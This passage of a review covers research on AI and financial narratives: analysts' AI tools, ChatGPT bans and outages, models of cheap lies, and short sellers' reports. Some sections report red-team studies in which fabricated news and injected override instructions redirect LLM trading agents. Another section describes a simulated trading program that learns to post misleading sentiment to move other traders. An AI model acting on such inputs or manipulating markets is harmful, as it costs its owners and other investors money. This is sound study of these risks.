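Results from websites may not apply to professional analysts, who have editors, compliance departments and expensive data. Xue and colleagues studied what happened after FactSet introduced its Mercury AI tool in December 2023. The September 2026 version of their paper uses 46,853 report-firm pairs from January 2022 to October 2024, covering 413 analyst teams at 21 brokerages. A report that covers three companies can contribute up to three pairs.

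The researchers couldn't see who used Mercury, so they compared how reports that cited FactSet as a source changed after the launch with how other reports changed. They mostly compared reports by the same analyst, after accounting for changes at the brokerage and the company under review.

This method counts some reports as AI-assisted when they weren't, and misses others written with tools such as ChatGPT. Xue and colleagues argue that both errors make their estimates too small. That is true if the errors are unrelated to the results, but they may not be, because analysts might turn to FactSet for particular kinds of report. Two checks make the method more credible. Reports that cited FactSet scored as more AI-written on GPTZero after the launch, and the researchers found no similar changes when they repeated the analysis with Bloomberg, Refinitiv and Capital IQ in place of FactSet.

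After the launch, the FactSet reports contained 26% more distinct sources, 24% more topics and 21% more analytical methods, relative to other reports. The number of charts and other figures with a named source grew particularly fast. An LLM counted these items. Two research assistants checked 198 passages and found error rates of about 3% for sources, 11% for topics and 9% for methods. The analysts were also more likely to publish within three days of a company's results.

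Their earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to those of other analysts. The measure is

accuracy = (median error of recent forecasts − analyst's own error) / standard deviation of recent errors

If recent forecasts of the toolmaker's earnings missed by a median of 10 cents a share, with a standard deviation of 4 cents, an analyst who missed by 8 cents would score 0.5. The average score in the study was 0.435, which is positive because new forecasts are usually more accurate than older ones. After Mercury's launch, the score for FactSet reports fell by 0.157 relative to other reports, about a third of that average. In the toolmaker example, that drop would make the miss about 0.6 cents larger.

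The decline was concentrated among overloaded analysts, meaning those who followed many companies, worked in small teams, or revised forecasts for at least two companies on the same day. It was largely insignificant among other analysts. An earlier draft stressed a larger average increase in forecast errors, but the September 2026 version argues more narrowly that AI gives busy analysts more material than they can check and combine.

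This argument has decent support. After the launch, the FactSet reports contained a more contradictory mix of good and bad signals, and reports with more contradictory signals had less accurate forecasts. The signals still predicted the direction of the company's earnings as well as before. Accuracy also didn't fall more in the reports that came out soonest after results, which makes haste a less likely cause.

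Xue and colleagues also trained a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, to forecast earnings. It used counts of the reports' signals, the company's past financial figures and other analysts' recent forecasts. Its accuracy didn't decline after the launch, and they take this as evidence that the reports' information was still good and the analysts were overwhelmed.

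This test is weaker than it looks. Past earnings and other analysts' forecasts are strong predictors on their own, so the program may have made little use of the reports' signals. In that case, its accuracy would have held up even if the reports had become worse. The test also couldn't detect a fabricated figure that left the direction of a signal unchanged, so hallucination may still have contributed.

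The FactSet reports also drew 21% less abnormal trading volume relative to the sample's average. Perhaps clients found them harder to use or thought they contained less new information. Either explanation would be more reassuring than clients taking a large number of sources as a sign of careful work. Clients see the extra charts immediately but learn about the extra forecast error only when the company reports its results.

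These findings come from a narrow part of the industry. Five large brokerages published nearly 80% of the reports, and the sample excludes reports that repeated an existing earnings forecast.

### A model's leanings in analysts' ratings

Li and Yu looked for signs that analysts who use AI also adopt the opinions in its output. They asked ten LLMs survey questions that other researchers had asked fund managers about environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues. On a scale from 0 to 4, the models' ratings of the financial importance of environmental and social issues averaged 2.84, compared with 2.29 for the fund managers.

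They then identified 59 analysts, out of 811, who had published at least one report with detected AI text. The companies these analysts rated Buy had an average ESG score from the ratings firm MSCI of 4.17 before the first such report and 4.52 afterwards. The analysts also became more optimistic about high-scoring companies relative to other analysts who covered the same companies.

If the link were causal, this would be a clear case of a model's framing bias reaching published recommendations. But so few reports were flagged that many could be false alarms, as the earlier calculation showed. ESG passages also tend to be formulaic, which might make a detector more likely to flag them and could help explain why 70% of the flagged reports discussed ESG, compared with 35.5% of the others. The change in ratings is harder to explain this way, although analysts who took on more ESG work might have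 changed both their prose and their recommendations.

### What happened when ChatGPT disappeared

Italy banned ChatGPT for about a month from 31 March 2023. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that analysts in Italy then issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same Italian companies. This is a good comparison because news about a company should reach both groups. The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), also reports that forecasts became less accurate. The negative effects were larger for analysts with a technical background and for those whose earlier reports looked more AI-written, as one would expect if losing ChatGPT was the cause.

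Forecasts got worse when Italian analysts lost access to ChatGPT and also when busy analysts gained an AI tool from FactSet. Xue and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT saved time on routine work such as summarizing, while FactSet's tool supplied more material to check. If they are right, AI's effect on accuracy depends on whether it reduces an analyst's workload or adds to it. The two studies also differ in country, year and model, so this explanation needs a direct test.

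Bid-ask spreads on Italian shares widened during Italy's ban on ChatGPT, and investors reacted more strongly to earnings announcements, which suggests that prices had reflected less information beforehand. According to WashU Olin's *A cautionary tale* (2023), the spreads widened most for companies with few institutional investors, few analysts and few foreign investors. Foreign investors could still use ChatGPT, so where there were many of them, they may have made up for some of the lost analysis.

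The ban could also have affected spreads through its effect on the companies themselves. Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* reports that shares in Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7% during the ban. If investors were less sure what those companies were worth, dealers might have widened their spreads even if every investor had kept access to ChatGPT.

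It is also unclear how long the ban had much effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* tracked more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered. The researchers also examined Google searches and the use of Tor, which can help people get around a ban by hiding their location. Analysts may have been slower than programmers to find a substitute, but some presumably did.

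ChatGPT outages provide shorter and more frequent tests. According to Li and Yu's summary, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found that trading volume, price impact and intraday volatility all fell during outages. Price impact is how far a trade of a given size moves the price. It tends to be high when some traders know more than others, so the fall suggests that informed traders had been using ChatGPT and stopped trading without it. Hirshleifer and colleagues report that Cheng, Lin and Zhao also found that AI-assisted trading made prices more informative in the long run.

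*Generative AI and Asset Management* also used outages, this time to study hedge funds. Funds that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns 3% to 5% a year higher than those that didn't, while other kinds of investment company saw no significant gain. This fits with some professionals trading on AI output, but the benefits may go mainly to investors who already had an advantage.

*GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* interprets AI-assisted trading less favourably. It uses 21 full ChatGPT outages from 2023 and 2024 and concludes that AI makes retail investors herd. If many investors ask the same model, their mistakes no longer cancel out, and diversification protects them less. Both interpretations can be partly right, since lower volatility during an outage could reflect a drop in informed trading, a drop in herding, or both.

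The findings on liquidity seem to conflict. Shares became more costly to trade when Italy banned ChatGPT, but price impact fell during ChatGPT outages. The length of the interruption could explain the difference. During an outage of a few hours, dealers face fewer well-informed traders and little else changes. During a month-long ban, analysts also publish less, so the public has less information to trade on.

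Bans and outages of ChatGPT give better evidence of causation than comparisons of AI and human articles. But they cut off access for everyone in the affected market, including both the analysts drafting reports and the investors reading them. The results therefore show that AI use affected trading, but not how much of the effect came from machine-written narratives.

### Results from an earlier generation of AI

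Nearly all of this evidence comes from 2022 to 2024. The Seeking Alpha results are in effect older still, because several of the main associations Hirshleifer and colleagues found were concentrated in the period before the website banned AI articles. There were too few AI articles after the ban for a strong test.

Seeking Alpha has since started producing AI text itself through "Analyze with AI", a feature introduced around May 2025 that writes up-to-date company reports for paying subscribers. These reports have no human author whose experience readers can judge, and research on contributors' articles may be a poor guide to how investors use them.

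CXO Advisory describes a study by Cho, Huang, Pacelli and Rennekamp, revised in May 2026, of 1,734 Wall Street Journal articles from July 2024 to June 2025. About a third had AI summaries, which the newspaper labels, so the study doesn't depend on AI-detection software to identify them. The researchers compared how trading and returns responded to articles with and without summaries. They also tested whether business students remembered articles better or worse when they had read them with a summary.

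Traders in 2023 may have reacted weakly to AI articles partly because they could tell that AI had written them. If articles by newer models are less recognizable, investors will find them harder to discount and researchers will find them harder to detect.

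## Theory and simulations of mass-produced market narratives

People still wrote most investor narratives in the period those studies cover. There is no good data yet on a market where machine-written narratives outnumber human ones, so economists have modeled such markets mathematically, and computer scientists have simulated small ones.

### When lies become cheaper than the truth

Suppose an honest note on the toolmaker takes an analyst a day of research and a day of writing, while a dishonest note takes only the day of writing. If an LLM does the writing in a minute, the honest note still takes a day and the dishonest one takes almost no time. Both are faster to produce, so both will probably become more common, but the speedup is greater for dishonest notes. AI can speed up research too, which narrows the gap, but inventing a claim requires no research.

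Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, built a model of publishing around this cost ratio, *θ*, the cost of a lie as a fraction of the cost of the truth. Publishers in the model earn money from visits. A share *ω* of readers spots every lie at no cost, and the rest can't tell lies from truth. If both groups value new information equally, the condition for a market without lies simplifies to

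*ω* + *θ* > 1

When the sum is below 1, the share of lies among new items is

*P* = 1 − [*ωθ* / ((1 − *ω*)(1 − *θ*))]<sup>1/(1 − *σ*)</sup>

where *σ*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly readers' attention grows as publishers produce more. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet set it to 0.5 in their illustrations.

Suppose 60% of readers can spot lies. Publishers then produce no lies as long as a lie costs at least 40% as much to produce as a true item. If the cost falls to 30%, lies make up 59% of new items, and at 20% they make up 86%. A modest fall in cost can therefore take the market from no lies to mostly lies. These numbers illustrate the formula and aren't estimates for any real market.

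AI also reduces what honest publishers earn and can spend on research, because fewer people visit a publisher when a chatbot answers questions using its work. Stiglitz told Fortune (2026) that the model extends a paradox he described with Sanford Grossman in 1980, in which nobody has a reason to pay to collect information if prices already reflect all of it. Information in the new model also goes out of date, so publishers have to keep replacing it, and the supply can collapse if AI diverts enough visits. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet think hallucinations currently slow this process because people who can't rely on an AI answer still go to the source, so more accurate AI could be worse for original research.

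This mechanism fits some investor narratives better than others. Hirshleifer and colleagues explain that Seeking Alpha pays its contributors partly according to how many paying subscribers view their articles. This makes it similar to the publishers in the model. A bank that recovers the cost of research through trading commissions depends much less on visits.

As the volume of text grows, a smaller share of it can be checked. An editor who can check 20 articles a day can check all of them if 20 are submitted, but only a tenth if 200 are. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet also argue that markets produce too few corrections, because everyone benefits from a correction, including those who didn't pay for it.

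Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius (2025) raise a related concern in a model of social media platforms. According to Hirshleifer and colleagues, the model shows how AI can manipulate people and push their beliefs further apart. Hirshleifer and colleagues draw on both models to argue that AI can improve or distort the information on an investing website, depending on the site's rules and its users' sophistication. The contrast they found between Seeking Alpha and WallStreetBets fits this argument but doesn't prove it.

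### Why cheap text may persuade less

Readers can respond to a flood of cheaply produced text by trusting it less. Even in Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, there is a limit to how much lies multiply. As truthful items become scarcer, each one attracts more attention from the readers who can recognize it, so telling the truth becomes more profitable.

The model is probably too pessimistic because it leaves out reputation, so a publisher who lies loses nothing later. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet acknowledge that reputation could be an important addition, and cite field evidence that concern about AI misinformation lowered people's trust in news overall but raised demand for the most trusted sources. Established brokers might benefit in the same way. Traders also responded less to AI articles on Seeking Alpha, which looks like the kind of discount one would expect if reputation matters.

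AI can help readers spot lies, too. In the example where a lie costs 20% as much as the truth, raising the share of readers who can spot lies from 60% to 80% removes all the lies. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet expect AI to help liars more than readers, partly because people don't constantly verify what they read. They call this an open question and offer more examples than measurements.

In *Discussion of "The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem"*, the economist Wei Li (2025) points out that without realistic values for the model's main quantities, it is impossible to tell how large the effects are or which matter most. Li suggests letting readers in the model decide how much effort to put into checking, since AI could change the effort required, and letting liars choose whom to target. Targeting would make the model's conclusions more pessimistic, because a tailored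 lie might fool someone who would normally be well informed.

A stock market also rewards corrections in a way that news publishing doesn't. If a false rumour pushes the toolmaker's shares from $50 to $45, an investor who spends $1,000 disproving it breaks even by buying 200 shares and selling them after the price recovers. If AI cuts the cost of checking to $10, two shares are enough, which gives many more people a reason to check. This works best when a filing can settle the matter quickly, and less well for a rumour about private negotiations or for a small stock in which an investor can't buy many shares without moving the price.

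### Ten posts from one claim

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet assume that every publisher's information is different, so their model says nothing about repetition. A simple calculation shows why repetition matters.

Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that the toolmaker is about to lose its largest customer. The investor then reads a post claiming that it will, from a source that is twice as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio:

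new odds = old odds × 2 = (1/9) × 2 = 2/9

Odds of 2 to 9 are a probability of 18%. Nine more posts then repeat the claim. If their authors, or the LLMs they used, simply copied it from the first post, they would have done so whether or not it was true. Each copy therefore multiplies the odds by 1, and the probability stays at 18%. An investor who mistakes the ten posts for independent reports multiplies by 2 ten times instead:

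new odds = (1/9) × 2<sup>10</sup> ≈ 114

That is a probability of 99%. The two cases differ only in what the investor believes about where the posts came from.

Real cases usually fall in between, because an author who phones the customer before repeating the claim adds some evidence. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites research in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market provided about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Ten posts with that much overlap would raise the probability to roughly 23%.

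People copied rumours long before LLMs existed, but the copies used to share wording, which gave readers some chance of recognizing them. An LLM can write ten versions with different arguments and styles at almost no cost, so readers have to find out where each author got the claim. Such copies can also arise unintentionally. If ten vendors' tools summarize the same mistaken article, an investor who checks several of them will find that they agree.

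### A trading program that could also post

Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, tested whether a trading program would learn to use social media posts to its advantage without anyone telling it to. The simulation replayed five days of real Nasdaq orders for eight stocks and a fund that tracks the S&P 500. About every 30 seconds, the program chose how many shares to trade and how positive or negative to be about the stock. A small LLM, Llama 3.2, then wrote a post expressing the chosen sentiment. The program learned by trial and error to increase the value of its portfolio, and had no information about what its actions meant.

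One other simulated trader read the posts. About once a minute, it sampled a feed that also contained posts generated from the historical orders, classified the tone of each sampled post, and traded in the direction of the prevailing tone.

Byrd compared 180 runs in which the program could post with 180 in which it couldn't. Posting raised the program's average profit by about 50%, from $533 to $803, with gains in seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the program learned to influence the reader's trades, and through them the price. But the paper doesn't report how far prices moved.

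The program's profit grew by $270 while the reader's average loss grew by only about $2.50, so nearly all of the extra profit must have come from trading against the replayed orders. Traders had placed those orders long before the experiment and couldn't respond to the program. In a real market, they could cancel an order or trade against a suspicious price move, so the simulation probably overstates the profit from posting.

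The program also earned these profits in the same trading hour it had trained on. In an earlier test without posts, its average profit fell from more than $500 in the training hour to $20 in a later half-hour. Results varied so widely between runs that the $270 gain is only about 1.4 standard errors if the runs are independent, so it could easily be due to chance. Both sets of runs used the same trading days, so a paired comparison might give a clearer result, but Byrd doesn't report one.

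The simulation had no market surveillance, and the reader never learned to distrust the feed, so nothing discouraged manipulation. Byrd proposes a reader that learns from experience, which could show how much manipulation it takes before readers ignore the posts. The experiment makes it plausible that a program could learn to mislead other traders without being told to, but the evidence is weak.

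### AI agents as readers

Retail brokers now let customers connect AI agents that trade for them. Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with connected agents by September 2026, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* An agent may act on a false narrative before its owner sees it.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, studied this risk in about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. Their main agent used GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI. It received prices, technical indicators, its current position and the news, then chose to buy, sell or hold. Fabricated news changed its decision 62% of the time, compared with 14% for injected instructions meant to override its rules. The difference makes sense because the agent is supposed to act on news, and acting on a false report doesn't require it to break a rule.

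None of 150 decisions changed when the researchers repeated them without any added text, so random variation doesn't explain the result. The 14% rate is slightly too low because some injected instructions targeted tools the agent didn't have. Excluding those instructions, the rate was 16%.

The agent responded more to superficial signs of credibility than to evidence. When the researchers removed these signs from one fabricated claim without changing the claim itself, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%. Genuine breaking news has the same signs, so a filter based only on the text would have difficulty blocking false reports without also blocking true ones.

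More capable models offered only partial protection. The five strongest attacks succeeded 65% of the time against GPT-4o mini, 44% against GPT-4o and 45% against GPT-5. In a more realistic test, fabricated items that looked like ordinary headlines in the feed changed between 46% and 72% of decisions by four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers had selected the items that worked best on their main agent, so these rates overstate the effect of fabricated news in general. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when a label marked the item as adversarial, but did so 46% of the time when the item appeared as ordinary news. A safety test that labels its fake news could therefore greatly underestimate a model's vulnerability.

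Adding as many as 240 ordinary headlines to the feed didn't protect the agent. But these were general market headlines, and none contradicted the false claim, so the experiment doesn't test whether easily produced rebuttals would help. That question matters more for the argument that AI makes corrections easier.

Wang and Saxena also split the work among several agents. They tested each arrangement on eight stocks:

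| Who makes the decision | Decisions changed by fabricated information |
|---|---|
| One agent | 75% |
| Three analysts debate, then a trader decides | 74% |
| A news analyst reports to a risk reviewer, who reports to a trader | 28% |
| Three analysts report separately to a coordinator, who reports to a trader | 9% |

The debate looks like false confirmation inside a single system. The analysts discussed the same false item for two rounds, and the trader then saw three analysts who agreed. The coordinator instead compared the analysts' separate assessments and passed on a more cautious summary. Adding agents helped only when one of them was assigned to check the others' work. A more cautious trading policy also helped, cutting the average success rate from 70% under the most aggressive one to 28%.

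False news that changes an agent's decisions can leave it richer. Wang and Saxena replayed two months of prices for six stocks and gave agents repeated false good news. Starting with $10,000, these agents ended up $1,309 richer on average than undisturbed ones, mostly because one stock rose sharply. Agents given repeated false bad news ended up $309 poorer. The agents' trades didn't affect prices in the replay, so it can't show what would happen to other investors.

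In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested subtler falsehoods on Bitcoin data and found that they changed fewer decisions. Their system made small changes to the meaning of real news and learned from the agent's responses. Altered items made up 69.00% of the information the agent retrieved, but only 26.67% of decisions changed. Even that may overstate the effect of the text, because the system also altered the agent's instructions to induce biases such as overconfidence. Agents resisted better when they received structured evidence from past prices, which can expose a false account of a trend but can't disprove a new claim about a lawsuit.

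*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) measured how coordinated fake news affected trading agents' returns by replaying one October's trading in about 100 Nasdaq stocks. An agent that chose its own tools and actions earned 11.59% with genuine news, 7.81% without news, and 5.26% with the fake news, so the fake news was worse for it than no news. An agent that followed a fixed sequence of steps earned 5.83% with the fake news, and its portfolio never fell more than 0.99% from a peak. Yan and colleagues credit its fixed structure, but it also kept nearly three quarters of its money in cash, which would make almost any agent's returns steadier. The test covered only one month and left out trading costs, so it can't show which design is better.

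### When many agents read the same headline

One misled agent mainly harms its owner, but hundreds that sell at once could move the price. *Fake News, Real Crashes* argues that this could happen but does not measure it. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena simulated it using decisions by three 2026 models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Each model managed 300 shares and received recent prices, sometimes with an unsourced false report about the company. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they received the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. Without the report, Luna never traded, DeepSeek often sold after large falls if it was losing money, and Gemini often bought after falls if it had only just acquired its shares. A false report can therefore cause herding even among models that respond differently to price moves.

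Models sometimes recognize a famous hoax, which can make them look more sceptical than they are. After reading one from 2013, Gemini often identified it as a hoax and sold in 28% of cases. After reading a slightly altered version, it sold in 96%.

The simulated market had one stock, worth $100, and traders who bought when the price was below that and sold when it was above. The researchers added as many as 800 agents that followed the models' measured behaviour. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, and if it chose to sell, it sold all its shares in a single order.

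On its own, the false headline lowered the price by 0.1%. With 100 DeepSeek agents in the market, the price fell by at least 5% in 2% of runs. That share rose to 30% with 150 agents, 92% with 200 and 100% with 300. The speed of the selling mattered as well as the amount. Four hundred agents held 120,000 shares between them, and their sales pushed the price down by an average of 9.6% at its lowest point. When an ordinary selling program sold the same number of shares over ten minutes, with no agents present, the price fell by 2.6%.

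The researchers then tested several controls, here with 400 DeepSeek agents:

| Control after the false headline | Average deepest fall |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6% |
| Agents stop trading after a set loss | 3.6% |
| Agents' orders freeze for ten minutes after a sharp fall | 1.1% |
| Agents act only on news that a second source confirms | 0.1% |

Confirmation by a second source works only if that source is independent. When the check failed for half of the 400 agents, for instance because one outlet had copied another, the price still crashed in 88% of runs. An agent that accepts a copy as confirmation makes the same mistake as the investor who counted ten copies as ten reports.

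The trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks never started in 300 runs with the false headline, because it compares the price with its average over the previous five minutes, and that average was falling too. Ordinary stop-loss orders, which sell automatically after a fall, made the declines much worse because each sale triggered others. They led the price to collapse by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. The limits that helped prevented agents from trading rather than making them sell.

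These crash rates depend heavily on how the researchers built the market. If trades moved the price a tenth as much and the other traders bought ten times as many shares at each price, a crash would take roughly 2,000 agents instead of 200. Each agent held about $30,000 of the same stock, and nearly all of them read the same report, while Robinhood's 150,000 accounts can spread their money across thousands of stocks. The simulation shows that identical reactions, large positions and thin trading are dangerous in combination, but it doesn't measure how often they occur together.

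Its small set of traders could bias the results in either direction. The traders who buy after a fall know that the stock is worth $100, which makes the recovery too easy. Real traders might wonder whether the report was true and stay away. But the company can't issue a denial, and no new buyers arrive when the price becomes a bargain, which makes the crash too easy.

More capable models may not bring more variety. Wang and Saxena cite another simulation, by Ross and colleagues, in which LLM traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced a stock together, and more capable models acted more alike. Unlike the simulated market, real markets also give investors some protection because regulators and exchanges can investigate suspicious trades. Someone who sells a stock short before posting a false report leaves a record of the trade, and fear of an investigation may deter some people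 from posting one, even if an AI agent would believe it.

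## Short sellers' reports and what AI changes in them

It is usually legal to sell a stock short and then publish criticism of it, which is how activist short sellers make a living.

### How a report earns money

Suppose a short seller thinks the toolmaker's shares are overpriced at $50. The seller borrows 100,000 shares, sells them for $5 million, and publishes a report. A month after the sale, the seller buys the shares back and returns them to the lender. The lender charges 6% a year, or $25,000 for the month, and the report cost $150,000 to research and write.

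| Price at which the seller buys back | Gain or loss on the shares | After borrowing and report costs |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | +$1,000,000 | +$825,000 |
| $45 | +$500,000 | +$325,000 |
| $50 | $0 | −$175,000 |
| $60 | −$1,000,000 | −$1,175,000 |

The price has to fall by $1.75, or 3.5%, for the seller to break even. The seller can make at most $5 million before costs, if the shares become worthless, but the possible loss has no limit because a share price can keep rising. Each extra month costs $25,000. Sellers therefore have good reason to buy back the shares soon after publication, even if they expect the price to fall further.

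A short seller can instead buy put options, which give the right to sell shares at a fixed price until a set date. The buyer can lose no more than the price of the options, and a quick fall in the share price can multiply the money invested.

Some activist short sellers get money from larger investors. Global Relay's *The undercover hedge funds financing activist short sellers* describes hedge funds that back them out of public view, so readers of a report may not know everyone who profits from it.

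### Finding fraud

Managers hiding a fraud won't disclose it. A sell-side analyst earns little by accusing a company of fraud, but a short seller can earn a lot. If the accusation is true, the short seller's report also protects people who would otherwise have bought the shares at an inflated price.

Labaton, a law firm that represents investors in fraud cases, compares activist short sellers to independent detectives. It has an interest in praising them, since their findings can support its lawsuits. Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* notes that regulators went on to pursue some of Left's targets for fraudulent practices. This comment is more persuasive because Fenwick advises companies.

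Cases like these, and the earlier ones of Enron and Wirecard, show that short sellers can find real misconduct, but not how often they are right, because people remember the successes. A fall in the share price doesn't show that a report is right either. In August 2024 Hindenburg Research published reports on the server maker Super Micro and the software company iLearningEngines, and both stocks sank (Schwartz, 2024, *Short seller Hindenburg takes aim at AI hype, sinks two companies’ stocks*). Super Micro denied the allegations. The falls showed that investors took the reports seriously, but they might have done so even if the reports had been wrong.

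### Attacks under false names

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Short and Distort* (2020) by Joshua Mitts, a law professor at Columbia University. Mitts studied 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on mid-sized and large companies from 2010 to 2017. Share prices fell after the attacks and then sharply reversed. If the toolmaker's shares dropped from $50 to $45 and recovered to $49 a few days later, most of the drop would look like a mistake.

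Mitts put the total mispricing at $20.1 billion, an average of about $11.7 million per attack, or roughly 0.6% of the value of a $2 billion company. The average may not be typical, because large companies count for much more in a dollar total. A 1% error in the price of one $200 billion company would account for about a tenth of the total.

*Short and Distort* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes Mitts's study of 2,900 critical articles on Seeking Alpha. Mitts matched pseudonymous attacks with similar ones by authors who used their real names, which helps rule out the possibility that prices rebound after any criticism. He also found unusual options trading before the pseudonymous articles appeared, and concluded that their authors were probably manipulating prices.

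His explanation is that pseudonymous authors who lose investors' trust by misleading them can start again under another name, which named authors can't do. An early draft of *Short and Distort* (Mitts 2018) supported this with stylometry, the use of writing habits to identify an author, and reported that pseudonymous authors switched identities after losing credibility. The abstract of the published version doesn't mention this result.

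Investors might also have overreacted to provocative articles that their authors sincerely believed. In the online appendix, Mitts answers that coincidence can hardly explain why someone bought put options before an article came out. But an honest short seller would also buy them beforehand, so the purchases suggest that someone expected the price to fall but don't show that the author knew the article was false. Short sellers also push the price up when they buy back their shares, which could account for a little of the reversal.

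Carson Block, who runs the activist short seller Muddy Waters, wrote a 23-page rebuttal, *Distorting the Shorts* (Block, 2022). It accuses Mitts of misrepresentation and argues that Mitts's own data show that investors largely perceived the pseudonymous articles as correct. Block has an obvious interest in the matter, but Mitts also had dealings with a company on the other side. The Japan Times (2022) reported that weeks after publishing his analysis, Mitts approached Farmland Partners, a property company whose shares had plunged after an anonymous post questioned its solvency. He said that he wanted to be objective and that it was "important to have bears".

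Both interpretations of the data could be partly right. If prices rebounded strongly after a minority of the articles and never recovered after the rest, the average would show a reversal even though investors had accepted most of the articles. Mitts's results are decent evidence that investors overreacted to pseudonymous attacks on average, but weaker evidence that the writers meant to deceive them.

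### AI in the trade so far

Little is publicly known about short sellers' own use of AI, and well-documented examples of an established short seller drafting a report with an LLM are hard to find. That doesn't mean the practice is rare, since drafting leaves few traces and sellers have little reason to mention it. McDermott's *Short of Human*, a law firm's guide for companies, warns that recent incidents have shown how generative AI can create convincing fake short attacks.

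The advertising technology company AppLovin is a clearer example of a target using AI in its defence. When Muddy Waters attacked it in March 2025, its chief executive, Adam Foroughi, said that AI models such as Grok could disprove some of the technical claims "in minutes", according to CNBC's *AppLovin CEO urges investors to ‘dig deeper’ after short-seller report* (2025). A chatbot may well be able to check a claim against public technical documents, but it can't interview former employees or inspect a warehouse, and it may rely heavily on what the company has published about itself. Most of the models in Zhang's stock-picking records also favoured Buy over Sell, so a chatbot's assessment may favour a company over its critics.

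Another report on AppLovin shows that short sellers can publish serious errors without any known help from AI. In January 2026 CapitalWatch alleged that a major shareholder, Hao Tang, had ties to money laundering. AppLovin's shares fell 4.7% before the market opened, according to *AppLovin shares slide as short-seller alleges global money laundering ties* (2026). Barchart's *As Short Sellers Apologize, Should You Snap Up Embattled AppLovin Stock* reports that CapitalWatch withdrew key claims about Tang the next month, saying they "failed to meet our publication standards", and that the shares rose 14%. CapitalWatch said it had not properly checked a court judgment, according to Stocktwits' *Money Laundering Claims On AppLovin Shareholder Retracted By CapitalWatch*. An LLM could make the same mistake, but the retraction isn't evidence that one did.

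Other uses are plausible but speculative. Short sellers who investigate foreign companies may be using LLMs to translate local records. They could also use a model to screen thousands of filings for anomalies, but false alarms would be a problem. The best model in Panda's test of planted accounting errors raised no false alarms on 43 clean sets, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%. At that rate, screening 3,000 companies could produce around 200 false leads. A competent fraudster also makes the accounts add up, so the evidence has to come from outside the filing.

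### Cheap prose and expensive investigation

Cheaper writing would probably matter most for short sellers' reports in which writing is a large share of the cost. If the $150,000 toolmaker report required $130,000 of investigation and $20,000 of writing, an LLM that cut the writing cost to $1,000 would reduce the total only to $131,000.

For a company as large as the toolmaker, this hardly affects the decision to publish. The seller earns $500,000 from a 10% fall, far more than a report costs with or without the investigation. But if a company is so small that a seller can short only $200,000 of its stock without moving the price, a 10% fall earns $20,000. Before LLMs, an unfounded attack on it would have just broken even, leaving aside the borrowing fee. With an LLM, the attack makes a profit of $19,000, while an investigated report still loses $111,000.

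Small companies could therefore face more unfounded attacks without getting much more honest scrutiny. They also tend to have fewer analysts who could contradict a false claim. AI could increase honest scrutiny if it also made investigation cheaper, but in this example the cost of investigation would have to fall by about 85% for an honest report to break even. Shares in small companies can also be hard or expensive to borrow, which protects some of these companies from both honest and dishonest short sellers.

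AI makes text so cheap to produce that false articles can be profitable even when each one earns very little. In a criminal case unrelated to short selling, Shanghai police said that two suspects had used AI to publish about 700,000 false or distorted articles about businesses, for a profit of just over 80,000 yuan, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). That is a profit of about 0.11 yuan, or less than two US cents, per article.

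LLMs would help anonymous authors in particular. If Mitts is right that these authors escape the consequences of misleading people by changing names, an LLM makes it easier to start again under a new name. It can also vary an author's style, which would weaken the stylometric method he used to link one name to another. Investors may respond by ignoring unknown authors, as traders partly did with AI articles on Seeking Alpha. Known short sellers with good records would then gain influence, but honest newcomers and whistleblowers with good reason to stay anonymous would find it harder to be heard.

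### Opinion, false fact and defamation

US defamation law generally protects opinions based on facts that the author discloses accurately, but not provably false statements of fact that damage someone's reputation. "The toolmaker is overvalued because its underlying revenue fell 2%" is an opinion with its basis disclosed, while "The toolmaker forged its invoices" is a factual claim, even with "in our opinion" added. A target that counts as a public figure must also prove that the author knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

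A fabricated figure can turn a protected opinion into a false statement of fact. If an LLM adds an invented number of cancelled orders to an otherwise careful report and the author publishes it, the company can disprove the number from its own records. If the author never checked it, a court may have to decide whether publishing it was reckless or merely careless.

Lawyers at Paul Hastings, writing in Fortune (2025), advise targets to consider a defamation claim when a report contains factual statements that can be proven false. They also list milder responses, including a press release, a cease-and-desist letter and contact with regulators, and warn that reflexive denials can backfire. AppLovin sent CapitalWatch a cease-and-desist letter before the retraction. Tang has sued another short seller, Culper Research, over similar allegations, and says Culper refused to reconsider its report after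 he pointed out errors.

A lawsuit is a poor remedy for a small company attacked by an anonymous author. The company first has to find out who the author is, and long before a court rules, the share price may recover or the company may lose the chance to raise money. Suing also lets the defendant demand internal documents, which can be expensive to produce and may expose the company if it has been dishonest.

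### The case against Andrew Left

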